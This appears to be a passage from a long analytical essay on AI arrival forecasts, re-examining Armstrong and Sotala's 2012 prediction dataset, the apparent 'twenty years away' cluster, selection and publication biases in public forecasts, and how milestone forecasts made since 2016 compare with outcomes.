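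These rules suit some of the early forecasts better than others. Good's 1970 forecast of 1994, give or take ten years, becomes 1994. McCarthy's "five to 500 years" becomes 2229, which is 252 years after the forecast. Good's 1965 forecast, for some time in the twentieth century, gives an interval of 35 years if read as a deadline at the end of the century and 17 years if read as a range covering the rest of it.

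Armstrong had to make that choice for phrases like "within thirty years", and he decided each case after reading extracts. In the talk *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong (2012) called this process "somewhat subjective". He also kept any prediction about something close to AGI, whatever its exact definition, because he had too little data to divide the predictions further.

The midpoint rule can push predictions into the band that interested Armstrong. Someone who says "within forty years" may well expect to wait thirty-five, but a coder who reads the phrase as a range records twenty. Halving puts any deadline from 32 to 51 years ahead between 16 and 25. Armstrong was open about the problem. He put the spreadsheet online with *AI timeline prediction data*, which asked readers to work out their own dates and to fix their criteria before they started. The spreadsheet included his own 2007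 forecast of AI in 2207, which he no longer believed.

### A third of the predictions in one ten-year band

Armstrong and Sotala then subtracted the year of each prediction from the arrival year. Although they describe the cluster as "15 to 25 years", their counts are for 16 to 25:

| Label in the paper | Predictions | Predicted interval of 16 to 25 years | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Expert" | 62 | 21 | 34% |
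| "Non-expert" | 33 | 13 | 39% |
| All | 95 | 34 | 36% |

Armstrong's *AI timeline predictions* (2012), the blog post that first reported the results, started from a stereotype of 20 to 30 years and changed the band to 15 to 25 because the predictions did not quite fit the stereotype. A band chosen after looking at the data will usually hold more predictions than one chosen beforehand, so the count somewhat overstates the support for the original complaint. The post also dropped the twelve predictions more than 75 years ahead, which raised the share in the band to 40%.

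The sample is small too. A reader of the post suggested using the usual rough margin of error for a count, its square root, which gives 34 predictions plus or minus six, or between 29% and 42% of the total.

Outside the 15-to-25-year band, the predicted dates vary widely. Armstrong and Sotala found that gaps of fifty years between expert predictions were common, and seven of the 95 predictions were for dates after 2100. Most of the predictions must therefore be wrong by decades, whatever the true date is. They also compared 15 failed predictions with the full set and saw a similar pattern, but short-range predictions expire first, so they are bound to be overrepresented among the failures.

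### Dates near the end of the predictor's life

The Maes-Garreau law is a different explanation for the dates people choose. It holds that people predict exciting technologies will arrive in the last years of their own lives, just in time to benefit. Kevin Kelly of Wired magazine proposed it in 2007 and named it after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau. Maes had reportedly looked at public predictions of when people would upload their minds to computers, and found that each date matched the year the predictor would turn seventy. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, Kelly said the data were not kept.

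Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of these (22%) put human-level AI within five years of the predictor's expected death, so Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the Maes-Garreau law was false for human-level AI.

That count is a weaker test than it seems because it has no baseline. A fifty-year-old can expect to live about thirty more years, so if he predicts AI in 25 to 30 years for reasons unrelated to his own death, his date will still fall close to it. In a comment on Armstrong's blog post, Sotala gave figures from an earlier version of the test, which used the first prediction from each of 37 people and assumed that they would live to eighty. The median predicted date was two years after expected death, which fits the law. But the dates ranged from 41 years before expected death to 184 years after it, and only six were within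 five years of it, so they vary far too widely for the law to be much use.

Predictors' ages provide a better test. If everyone predicted human-level AI for about their eightieth birthday, thirty-year-olds would expect it in fifty years and sixty-year-olds in twenty, so age and predicted interval would have a strong negative correlation. AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017, which is practically zero. A few extreme dates can hide a correlation in a small dataset, so a weak effect might still exist. AI Impacts also suggests that the Maes-Garreau law may hold for mind uploading, which could save a person from death directly, but not for human-level AI.

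### The column that did not record expertise

Armstrong and Sotala thought their most damaging result was that experts and non-experts made similar predictions. If people who know the field give the same dates as journalists, expertise does not seem to help. In 2016 Katja Grace noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for expertise. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) explains what went wrong, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her.

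The spreadsheet had eight columns for how each person arrived at a prediction, such as by a causal model, a philosophical argument or "expert authority". The last apparently covered both experts who gave a date on intuition alone and non-experts who relied on what experts had told them. In the spreadsheet, 62 predictions were marked "expert authority" and the other 33 were not, matching the paper's counts of "experts" and "non-experts". An AI researcher who backed up a date with a model was therefore counted as a non-expert.

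Moravec, Good, Kurzweil and the AI researchers Rodney Brooks and Jürgen Schmidhuber each appeared at least once as an expert and at least once as a non-expert. These repeated names made up only a little over 10% of the data, but Grace found other entries in the wrong group. Goertzel, who has spent his career on AGI, was listed as a non-expert, and Darrach, the Life journalist, as an expert.

The paper therefore provides no evidence about whether experts know more than other people. It accidentally compared predictions that rested on expert intuition with predictions that did not. Grace doubted that this difference meant much, since whether someone like Kurzweil mentions his reasons on a given day hardly changes the date he predicts. The error does not affect the total of 34 in 95, which does not depend on who made the predictions. But it does invalidate the paper's argument, based on the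 cluster, that experts and amateurs must be guessing in the same way.

### Cleaning the data and coding two dates

AI Impacts had meanwhile edited the database for its own use, and its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes the changes. The group removed survey results, duplicates, entries that did not seem to be about general AI, and some data that seemed to have been collected in a biased way. When one person had made several predictions less than ten years apart, it kept only one. It also added a few predictions the original search had missed. At the last count, 65 entries remained of the original 95.

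AI Impacts also replaced Armstrong's single year for each prediction with two: the earliest year in which, according to the prediction, AI is more likely than not to exist, and the latest year in which it is less likely than not to exist. "AI will arrive in about 2045" gives 2045 for both. "AI will not be here by 2080" gives only the second, because the speaker hasn't said when AI would become likely.

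This avoids halving a deadline but introduces a different bias. Someone who says that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 is recorded as predicting 3000, although he may expect it in 2040. The recorded dates are therefore upper limits on when forecasters think AI becomes likely. Their median was 2037, compared with 2030 for Armstrong's midpoints, and the median predicted interval was thirty years.

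AI Impacts sorted people by what they worked on. It separated researchers who were trying to build general intelligence from other AI researchers, and put the rest under futurists and others. Armstrong used these groups to replace his faulty comparison, and Grace published his results:

| Group | Predicted interval of 10 to 25 years | More than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
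| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups are tiny. The percentages are consistent with 58 predictions. The first column would then include 7 of 13 AGI researchers, 6 of 22 AI researchers, 7 of 15 futurists and 1 of 8 others. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", but thought that every group except "others" preferred 10 to 25 years and that the AGI researchers were optimists. Among predictions made from 2000 onwards, the AGI researchers' median year was also earlier, at 2033 compared with 2051 for the AI researchers. But if the two groups had been alike, chance would have produced a gap as large as 7 of 13 against 6 of 22 in that direction about one time in nine.

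In the first version of the data, 36% of the predictions placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead. After the cleaning and recoding, the overall figure was again 36%, but for the wider range of 10 to 25 years. The share in the original range therefore shrank, unless no prediction in the cleaned data placed AI 10 to 15 years ahead.

### Predicted intervals over time

If people always predicted human-level AI twenty years away, the predicted interval would not depend on when they made the prediction. AI Impacts found a correlation of 0.13 between the two, so later predictors gave very slightly longer intervals. This often-cited evidence that the interval stays constant is weak, because with about sixty predictions the true correlation could plausibly be anything from −0.1 to 0.4. Most of the predictions also came from the decade or two before the analysis, so AI Impacts warns that little can be inferred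 from them about the long run.

The comparison of predictions from before and after 2000 has the same weakness. For any number of years ahead, the shares of earlier and later predictors who expected AI by then differed by at most about 15 percentage points. The groups contained about 18 and 41 people, and at those sizes the usual test for a difference between two distributions (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test) would detect a difference only if the gap were about 38 points or more, so the intervals could have changed a good deal without being detected.

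There is one sign that they did change. The six predictions from before 1980 all gave intervals below the median of thirty years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the chance of all six doing so would be

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^6 = \tfrac{1}{64} \approx 1.6\%$$

AI Impacts concluded that the earliest public predictions were probably more optimistic than later ones.

The calculation is fragile, though. The six predictions cannot include Turing's fifty-year one, which is reasonable to leave out because it was a milestone forecast. If it is included, six of seven predictions fall below the median, and the probability of a result at least that lopsided is 1 in 16. The calculation also assumes that the predictors formed their views independently, but Minsky, whom Muehlhauser quotes, wrote in 1961 that he believed Simon and his colleagues shared his view. The 1972 survey,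 with more than ten times as many people, had a median of about fifty years.

### How large a cluster to expect without a habit

Whether 36% is a lot depends on what share would fall in the band if people had no special liking for it. A simple assumption is that they spread their predictions evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that an answer between 5 and 10 years is as likely as one between 10 and 20, or between 20 and 40. This suits guesses about the distant future, where the difference between 5 and 10 years matters more than the difference between 80 and 85. If all intervals lie between 5 and 100 years, the share between $a$ and $b$ is

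$$\frac{\ln(b/a)}{\ln(100/5)}$$

For 16 to 25 years this gives $0.446/2.996$, or about 15%. For 10 to 25 years it gives about 31%.

In the original data, 34 of the 95 predictions fell 15 to 25 years ahead, compared with the 14 expected under this assumption. Chance would almost never produce such an excess if the predictions were independent. They were not, since some people appear several times, but removing a third of them would still leave an excess if the share in that range stayed the same.

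The cleaned data look very different, with 21 of 58 predictions falling between 10 and 25 years, compared with the 18 that the assumption implies. If the assumption were true, chance would produce at least 21 about one time in five. The excess comes from the AGI researchers and the futurists, who together put 14 of 28 predictions in that range, compared with an implied 9 or so. The AI researchers put 6 of 22 there, slightly fewer than the assumption implies.

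The starting assumption is a choice, however, and other choices give other answers:

| Assumed spread of predicted intervals | 16 to 25 years | 10 to 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Even on a log scale, 5 to 100 years | 15% | 31% |
| Even on a log scale, 1 to 1,000 years | 6% | 13% |
| Even on an ordinary scale, 0 to 100 years | 9% | 15% |
| Bell curve on a log scale, median 30 years, 22% beyond 75 years | 14% | 26% |
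| Observed | 36% (original data) | 36% (cleaned data) |

The bell curve's median comes from AI Impacts and its upper end from Armstrong's shares, so it resembles the cleaned data everywhere except, perhaps, in the 15-to-25-year band. Under all these assumptions, the original cluster is more than twice as large as expected, while the cleaned one ranges from barely noticeable to nearly three times as large as expected. The cleaned data show a strong habit of predicting 15 to 25 years ahead if a reasonable forecast could have been anything from next year to the year 3000, but almost none if it had to fall between 5 and 100 years. The narrower range seems closer to how people answer, because in the 1990s hardly anyone who expected AI the next year would have called it human-level AI, and people who expect it in eight hundred years seldom give a date.

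An excess of predictions 15 to 25 years ahead could arise without self-interest, because people like round numbers such as 20 and 25. The usual explanation is that predictors choose a date close enough to make their work seem important and far enough away that nobody will hold them to it. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) found weak evidence of a tendency to predict AI in around twenty years, and little evidence that a bias caused it.

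### A fixed interval or a fixed date

The predictors may also have agreed on a calendar year. In the comments on *How We’re Predicting AI — or Failing to* on the forum LessWrong, a reader suggested that experts since the 1970s had been converging on dates before 2050. Because most of the predictions were recent, predictions of the same date would also fall a similar number of years ahead. Armstrong replied that predictors very rarely cited each other and that he had seen no sign of a consensus. The reader answered that people absorb ideas they never cite, and proposed checking whether experts still said 2040 once the 2020s and 2030s came.

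His suggestion fits how the data were collected. Many of the forecasts came from Kruel's interviews in 2011 and 2012. Over so short a period, someone who always says "in twenty years" gives almost the same answer as someone who always says "in 2031". Telling them apart requires predictions made in widely separated years, and the database has very few of those. The foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) describes a chart of the individual forecasts and the surveys together as clustering around 2040 to 2050. That range of calendar years fits the recent predictions as well as "twenty years away" does.

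Forecasts made since then fit neither a fixed interval nor a fixed date. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that the median Metaculus forecast for AGI fell from fifty years away in 2020 to seven years away, in 2033, by February 2026. It would still have been fifty years away if the interval were fixed, and forty-four if the date were. For the large surveys of researchers, AI Impacts gives a median of 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023, so the predicted interval dropped from 38 years to 24 within a year.

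"Always twenty years away" therefore fairly describes the most common answer in the public predictions collected up to 2012, especially those from AGI researchers and futurists. It is not a general rule, because nearly two thirds of those predictions fell outside the range of 15 to 25 years, the earliest ones may have been shorter, and recent forecasters have changed their estimates of the time remaining by decades. Forecasters have some reason to suspect that a new prediction of twenty years is a default answer, but this objection doesn't apply to a prediction of three or sixty years.

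Even if every prediction fell 15 to 25 years ahead, that would not show how far to move a forecast date, because people who learn little from each passing year can reasonably keep giving the same interval. Armstrong advised widening the range of forecast dates, mostly because predictors disagreed with each other. When someone at his 2012 talk asked whether that meant expecting AI later than people commonly thought, he said that uncertainty should grow in both directions, since a crucial insight might arrive tomorrow. His own 80% range was 5 to 100 years, or 2017 to 2112.

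## Correcting the record for selection

The databases contain only the dates that people chose to publish and that someone later found. Most of the resulting selection effects make the record look more optimistic than opinion in the field was. Some of these effects are easy to show with arithmetic, but estimates of their size come from very small samples.

### Why failed predictions are short

A prediction can fail only after its date has passed, so any list of failures contains too many short predictions. Armstrong and Sotala nevertheless inferred, from the resemblance between their 15 failed predictions and the full set, that current predictions probably had the same flaws. AI Impacts rejects this inference and uses an imaginary case to explain why. For thirty years, people divide their predictions evenly between ten, twenty and thirty years ahead. Suppose, for example, that three people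 make predictions in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, and that human-level AI has not arrived by the end of 2010:

| Year of prediction | Ten years ahead | Twenty years ahead | Thirty years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 1990, failed | 2000, failed | 2010, failed |
| 1990 | 2000, failed | 2010, failed | 2020, open |
| 2000 | 2010, failed | 2020, open | 2030, open |

Three of the six failed predictions were for ten years and only one was for thirty, although people made both kinds equally often. If three more people divide their predictions in the same way in 2010, the full set stays evenly split and the failures still don't resemble it. The two would match only if the new predictors behaved differently. With nine new predictions, six would have to be for ten years, three for twenty and none for thirty. So if failed predictions look like the full set, recent predictors probably differ from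 earlier ones, which weakens the case for expecting them to fail in the same way.

The distortion would disappear if the rounds of predictions were a century apart, because every old prediction would have expired. In the real database, both the typical predicted interval and the typical gap between predictions are about twenty years, so the distortion matters. But the resemblance that Armstrong and Sotala saw is weak evidence in either direction, because with only 15 failures, a share of one third has a standard error of 12 percentage points.

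A list of failures also exaggerates the size of past errors. If human-level AI arrives in 2015 in the imaginary case, the six failures were too early by an average of almost twelve years. But the three open predictions are five, five and fifteen years too late, so on average, all nine were only five years too early. A forecaster who learned from the failures alone would make more than twice the correction that the full record supports. The real list of failures also can't yet include open predictions such as Kurzweil's 2029 or those of the 42% of respondents in the 1972 poll who chose more than fifty years.

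### Who states a date in public

Even a complete list of old predictions would probably be biased towards early dates. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons. People tend to state beliefs that they think others don't share, which is perhaps why "homeopathy works" gets more Google hits than "homeopathy doesn't work". This favours both very early and very late dates. But people who expect human-level AI in a decade worry about it more than people who expect it in a century, so they talk about it more, and publishers are probably more interested in what they write.

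Other distortions come from how people collect predictions. Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The original database counted Kurzweil's side as a prediction and left out Kapor's. It also included several estimates of "70 years" from a group who had apparently been asked to choose between "within 70 years", "much later" and "never". The compilers recorded the first answer and ignored the other two. If the question had said 40 years, the database would have listed estimates of 40 years. AI Impacts has tried to remove such entries from its edited version.

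A careful compiler cannot always avoid this problem. AI Impacts imagines ten people writing books about the year 2050, each expecting AI in a different decade of the century. The five who expect it before 2050 mention it, and the other five have no reason to. The median of all ten dates is about 2050, but the median of the five that a compiler can find is in the 2020s.

Anders Sandberg, a futures researcher, suspected a similar bias in technology predictions generally. Pessimists may ignore the question because they consider a technology impossible or irrelevant, or they may be reluctant to give their long timescales because they find them so uncertain. The second group matters most for the right tail, because someone who would answer "between twenty and three hundred years" has a long right tail but usually leaves no date to collect. McCarthy, who gave a range of five to 500 years, was an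 exception.

The early record may be missing many sceptics for this reason. Muehlhauser thinks most early AI scientists may have expected slower progress than Simon and Minsky but had less motive to write about it. He quotes Shannon's description of a chart on which the mathematician Ed Moore arranged scientists who worked with computers. Those who felt that computers were already doing something close to thinking were at the far left, and those who saw "merely glorified slide rules" were at the far right. Moore put Shannon slightly left of centre. The chart was about how much computers resembled brains, so it isn't direct evidence about expected dates. But Shannon thought machines cleverer than people were a long way off, and if he was on the more enthusiastic side, many of his colleagues probably expected even slower progress.

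Some recent evidence suggests that public voices are unrepresentative. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report a 2024 survey of more than 4,000 researchers. Only 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry, despite its prominence in the media and in policy, while 5% named hype. They also cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Neither result measures bias in forecast dates, because a researcher can expect AGI soon and still worry more about jobs, or expect it soon from some new approach.

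### Public statements compared with surveys

Surveys offer a way to measure the effect, because they should suffer less from it. People who agree to take a survey usually do so before they see the questions, and then answer by default, whether or not they have anything exciting to say. Answering takes far less effort than writing a book, and anonymity removes most of the publicity. AI Impacts therefore compared the medians of seven surveys with those of public statements by similar people:

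| Survey | Main respondents | Median in similar statements | Median in survey | Difference in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kruel's interviews | AI researchers | 2051 | 2062 | +11 |
| Kruel's interviews | AGI researchers | 2033 | 2031 | −2 |
| AGI-09 conference | AGI researchers | 2033 | 2040 | +7 |
| Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) | AGI researchers and others | 2033–2062 | 2050 | Within range |
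| Klein | Futurists and others | 2030–2062 | 2050 | Within range |
| AI@50 conference | AI researchers and others | 2051–2062 | 2056 | Within range |
| Bainbridge | Others | 2062 | 2085 | +23 |

The four numerical differences average almost ten years, so surveys seem to give either dates about a decade later than statements do or roughly the same dates. However, AI Impacts gives the median for "others" as 2062 in this comparison but as 2101 elsewhere on the same page, where the median covers six people who made statements from 2000 onwards. With the later figure, Bainbridge's respondents gave a date 16 years earlier than comparable public predictors did, and the four differences average zero.

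The comparison is also weakened by overlap, since Kruel's interviews supply two of the four numbers but are counted among the statements too. The gap between statements and surveys may be larger than it appears, because the AI@50 figure is a minimum (most respondents chose more than fifty years or never) and the dates recorded for statements are upper limits. AI Impacts calls the comparison "rough and non-rigorous" and estimates the difference at zero to two decades, while its page on publication bias gives less than a decade. An effect of up to a decade is plausible, but the data don't rule out zero effect.

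Armstrong and Sotala also found later dates in survey data, but they compared mostly recent statements with the 1972 poll. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of being asked for a prediction from the effect of forty years of history.

The two rows for AGI researchers show differences of only −2 and +7 years. These researchers seem to have given much the same dates whether they volunteered them or were asked, so publicity probably doesn't explain why their dates are early.

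### Optimists join the field

People who expect rapid progress in AI are more likely to work on it, and AI researchers who think human-level AI is feasible soon are more likely to try to build it. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* treats a forecast as a mixture of what someone knows about AI and a general outlook that has little to do with that knowledge. Experts know more, but they also entered the field partly because of their outlook. On this model, they will predict earlier dates than randomly chosen people who had learned just as much.

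In predictions made since 2000, the median AGI researcher's date is 18 years earlier than the median AI researcher's, which fits this explanation. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* shows that the gap grows from about five years between the two groups' earliest dates to at least sixty between their latest. AGI researchers therefore differ from other AI researchers mainly in that fewer of them expect a very long wait. A collection that relies heavily on AGI researchers will mostly be missing late dates, so correcting it should lengthen the right tail more than it moves the early dates.

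Some of the gap may come from AGI researchers knowing something their colleagues missed, and some from wishful thinking about their own projects. AI Impacts therefore treats the gap as a rough upper limit on the bias. It also argues that most of any bias is in the AGI researchers' forecasts, because they are the smaller group. Suppose that one AI researcher in ten works on AGI, and that the AGI researchers' average date is 18 years earlier than everyone else's. The average for the whole profession is then 1.8 years earlier than that of the other researchers and 16.2 years later than that of the AGI researchers.

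A survey by FHI, a research institute at Oxford, found little difference between the forecasts of academics in computer science and those of academics in other subjects. That could mean that optimists are not much more likely than others to join a technical field. But FHI ran the survey at a 2011 AGI conference, which the people from other subjects had also chosen to attend.

AGI researchers are an optimistic group and make more than their share of the predictions, so they distort the average. They made 13 of the 41 statements since 2000, and about 80% of the surveys that AI Impacts had recorded were aimed at AI or AGI researchers, around half of them at AGI researchers. The median of all 41 statements is 2042, nine years earlier than the AI researchers' median of 2051. AI Impacts concludes that the combined predictions are too early "by roughly decades". That seems too strong, because it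 depends on the gap between AI researchers and outsiders, and there are only six recent outsiders.

Newer forecasts show a similar order. 80,000 Hours lists when different groups thought AGI had a 25% chance of having arrived:

| Group | When they answered | 25% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders of AI companies | January 2025 | 2026 |
| Metaculus forecasters | January 2025 | 2027 |
| Samotsvety, a team of superforecasters with an interest in AI | 2023 | About 2029 |
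| Published AI researchers | 2023 | About 2032 |
| Superforecasters in a general tournament | 2022 | 2047 |

The groups with the strongest interest in AI gave the earliest dates. But the groups that gave earlier dates also answered more recently, and the group that gave the latest dates answered before ChatGPT came out. Selection can explain why a group's forecasts are early without showing that they are wrong. 80,000 Hours thinks the company leaders have historically been too optimistic, but also the most accurate about recent progress.

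### A narrow sample

The earliest AI scientists, the 1990s futurists and Kruel's interviewees supplied 46 of Muehlhauser's 65 forecasts, or 71%. His printed count for everyone else is 29, which would make the total 75 and the share 61%. Since he gives the share as about 70%, the 29 should probably be 19.

The futurists discussed the subject with one another for years, so their 18 forecasts contain less information than 18 independent ones. If every pair of forecasts in a group of $n$ has the same correlation $\rho$, the group's average is only as informative as the average of

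$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasts. With $\rho = 0.5$, the 18 futurists count as about two people. Nobody seems to have measured the real correlation, but it is probably well above zero.

Kruel's interviewees were more varied, and included the mathematician Timothy Gowers, the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and the historian Richard Carrier. But most of the interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website created by MIRI, so the people who compiled MIRI's database could easily find them.

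The narrow sample does not bias the dates in a single direction. The futurists gave early dates, while the AI researchers whom Kruel interviewed gave later ones than comparable public statements. Muehlhauser also came across several suitable forecasts missing from the collection, and he advised against drawing strong conclusions from its patterns. These problems are a reason to be less confident in any correction based on the collection, rather than to make the correction larger.

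### Which correction to use

A date that someone volunteers in a book or an interview should be moved modestly later. The estimate of up to a decade comes from statements with a median predicted interval of about thirty years, so it stretches the interval by at most a third. Stretching makes more sense than adding ten years to every prediction, because it turns a prediction of three years into four instead of thirteen. It also moves late dates more than early ones, as the comparison between AGI researchers and other AI researchers suggests it should.

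If the speaker is trying to build AGI, lengthening the forecast further may be justified. Measured from 2011, the medians of 2033 and 2051 were 22 and 40 years away, a ratio of about 1.8. Applying both corrections in full would turn a forecast of three years into about seven. That is an upper limit, since some of the gap between the medians may reflect knowledge rather than bias. When a track record for similar public statements is available, it is a better guide than these corrections. Todd found that what company leaders expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen months, and that error already includes any effect of optimists being more likely to speak up.

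The correction for publication should not be applied to surveys, because it is an estimate of the gap between public statements and surveys. Adding a decade to a public statement of 2040 gives 2050, roughly what a survey of similar people might have found. Adding another decade to the survey's 2050 gives 2060, which the comparison does not support.

Survey answers need other checks, starting with who was invited. AI Impacts notes that several older surveys drew on AGI conferences, so their respondents probably leaned towards optimism. Grace and colleagues invited authors from six leading AI venues, paid them to take part and limited what they could learn about the content beforehand. Only 15% responded, but the team found no sign of response bias large enough to change the results much. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive,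 so people promoting a cause probably did not dominate the answers.

The wording of the question made a larger difference than any likely publication bias. Some respondents gave the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of being feasible, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others gave the probability for fixed years, and their answers implied 34 years. Since neither wording is clearly right, the gap justifies a wider distribution but gives no obvious reason to prefer a later median.

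Some survey dates do need to be moved later, because they are conditional on AGI arriving. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert date for AGI is 2050, but this assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The experts gave that an 80% chance, so their probability of AGI by 2050 is about 40%. If we interpolate between their median and their 75% date of 2065, the probability reaches 50% around 2057. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of two separate questions.

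Moving a survey's dates later without a specific reason like this one could easily make them less accurate, because the researchers and superforecasters in Todd's comparison had already underestimated progress.

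## Scoring the forecasts made since 2016

Most arrival forecasts made since 2016 give dates still in the future, so nobody can score them yet. Milestone forecasts are more informative because once a milestone has arrived, anyone can see how far off the forecast was and in which direction.

### Milestones that arrived early

In August 2025 Todd joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute runs to collect regular forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters and the public. His own forecasts were mostly more optimistic than the panel's, but several still predicted much slower progress than occurred. The table shows the main results Todd reported in October 2026, including some forecasts by other groups.

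| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Just over 3 hours in spring 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
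| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a major unsolved maths problem | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath, and the result was 94%. Benchmark scores can climb steeply within months, so it is fairer to measure the error in time than in percentage points. AI had passed 32% by the end of 2025, which makes his forecast at least a year too late. He also forecast 97% for 2030, and AI came within three points of that more than three years early.

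Todd blames two mistakes. First, AI progress had sped up in 2024, and many of his forecasts fell halfway between the new trend and the slower old one. Second, he failed to appreciate that early scores tend to grow by a constant proportion. If a score rises from 5% to 10% in six months, adding five points every six months gives a forecast of 20% a year later, while doubling the score every six months gives 40%.

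Most of the progress that experts expected by the end of 2026 in METR's 80% time horizon had happened before the forecasting survey closed. This horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes four times out of five. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026, and the longest horizon on record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

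That result was still slightly below the experts' median. But Todd's forecast of 6 hours by the end of 2026 seemed on track in October, and 6 hours would be nearly double what the experts expected. The panel's median forecasts for when the horizon would reach 8 hours were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. If the horizon reaches 6 hours in December and keeps growing at the rate it has since the spring, it will pass 8 hours in about April 2027.

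These errors are not fully independent, because a forecaster who underestimates the general pace of AI progress will be too slow on mathematics, programming and revenue. One mistake could therefore account for most of the errors in the table. Three of Todd's formal forecasts fell within the ranges he gave, and the other two were much too slow. His revenue forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may prove too high. He and most other forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

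### A forecast of 2054 that came true in 2026

The largest error in the table comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their median date for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. AI solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, in September 2026. By late November, *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands*, a draft plan for Dutch mathematics (Brune and van Erven, 2026), also listed the Riemann hypothesis among the problems resolved with substantial help from AI.

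The researchers therefore expected it to take about 29 years, but it took less than two. Todd did little better, giving it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He had thought there might be a wide gap between answering difficult questions with known answers, as on FrontierMath, and having new insights. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted the progress, in July 2025. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

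In 1957, when machine mathematics was a year or two old, Simon expected a computer to prove an important new theorem within ten years. That was far too optimistic, and later forecasters badly underestimated the field shortly before it succeeded.

### Less clear results in earlier rounds

Milestone forecasts made before 2024 were less clearly pessimistic. In the 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, the median respondent expected AI to translate languages by 2024, write high-school essays by 2026 and drive a truck by 2027. Language models could do the first two by about 2023, so the translation forecast was nearly right and the essay forecast was about three years too late. The survey's median dates for working in a shop (2031), writing a bestseller (2049) and performing surgery (2053) are still in the future. Forecasts in a Metaculus tournament on AI progress also showed no clear bias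 in either direction.

One early result does resemble the recent ones. In July 2022 Lifland wrote that he and "the crowd" had "badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU", benchmarks of competition mathematics and academic knowledge. His remark appears in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which collects its members' old forecasts.

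Forecasters can also be too optimistic about one measure and too pessimistic about another in the same year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) cites a survey of forecasts for the end of 2025. Respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests AI on fixing real software faults, to be 88%, but it was 81%. The leading AI companies earned about twice what respondents expected. Correcting for a general bias towards caution would have made the software forecast worse.

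### Forecasts that were too early

Company leaders and some other prominent people have made the opposite error. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is a small website that grades public predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five of the eleven on its list and counted four as failures:

- The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021.
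- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025.
- Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.
- Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

The one success was a prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

One success in five is a poor record, but AI Forecast Ledger selects "the loudest public predictions about AI", which tend to have short deadlines and so are settled first. The grades also depend on judgement. The website counts Altman's prediction about agents as a miss, while Lifland and Kokotajlo gave a rating of "fairly accurate" to their own passage predicting that AIs would "function more like employees" in 2025. Both verdicts are defensible, because a few agents were doing real programming work that year but most offices had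 none.

Of the four failed forecasts, only Musk's was about when human-level AI would arrive. He has since moved his date later, to 2027.

The passage about employees comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025. It describes month by month how AI might progress from simple agents to superintelligence by the end of 2027. Many readers thought it wildly optimistic. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo checked its numerical predictions for 2025 and found that progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. They raised that estimate to about 75% in July, and by October Todd estimated 70% to 90%.

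If events come at a fraction $p$ of the scenario's pace, something that the scenario places $T$ months after publication will be late by

$$T\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)$$

months. An event 20 months into the scenario would be about nine months late at a pace of 70%, and two months late at 90%. Compared with Simon's 1960 forecast, which is 46 years overdue unless current systems already qualify, these are tiny errors, though Simon was forecasting across decades and the scenario had been out for only eighteen months.

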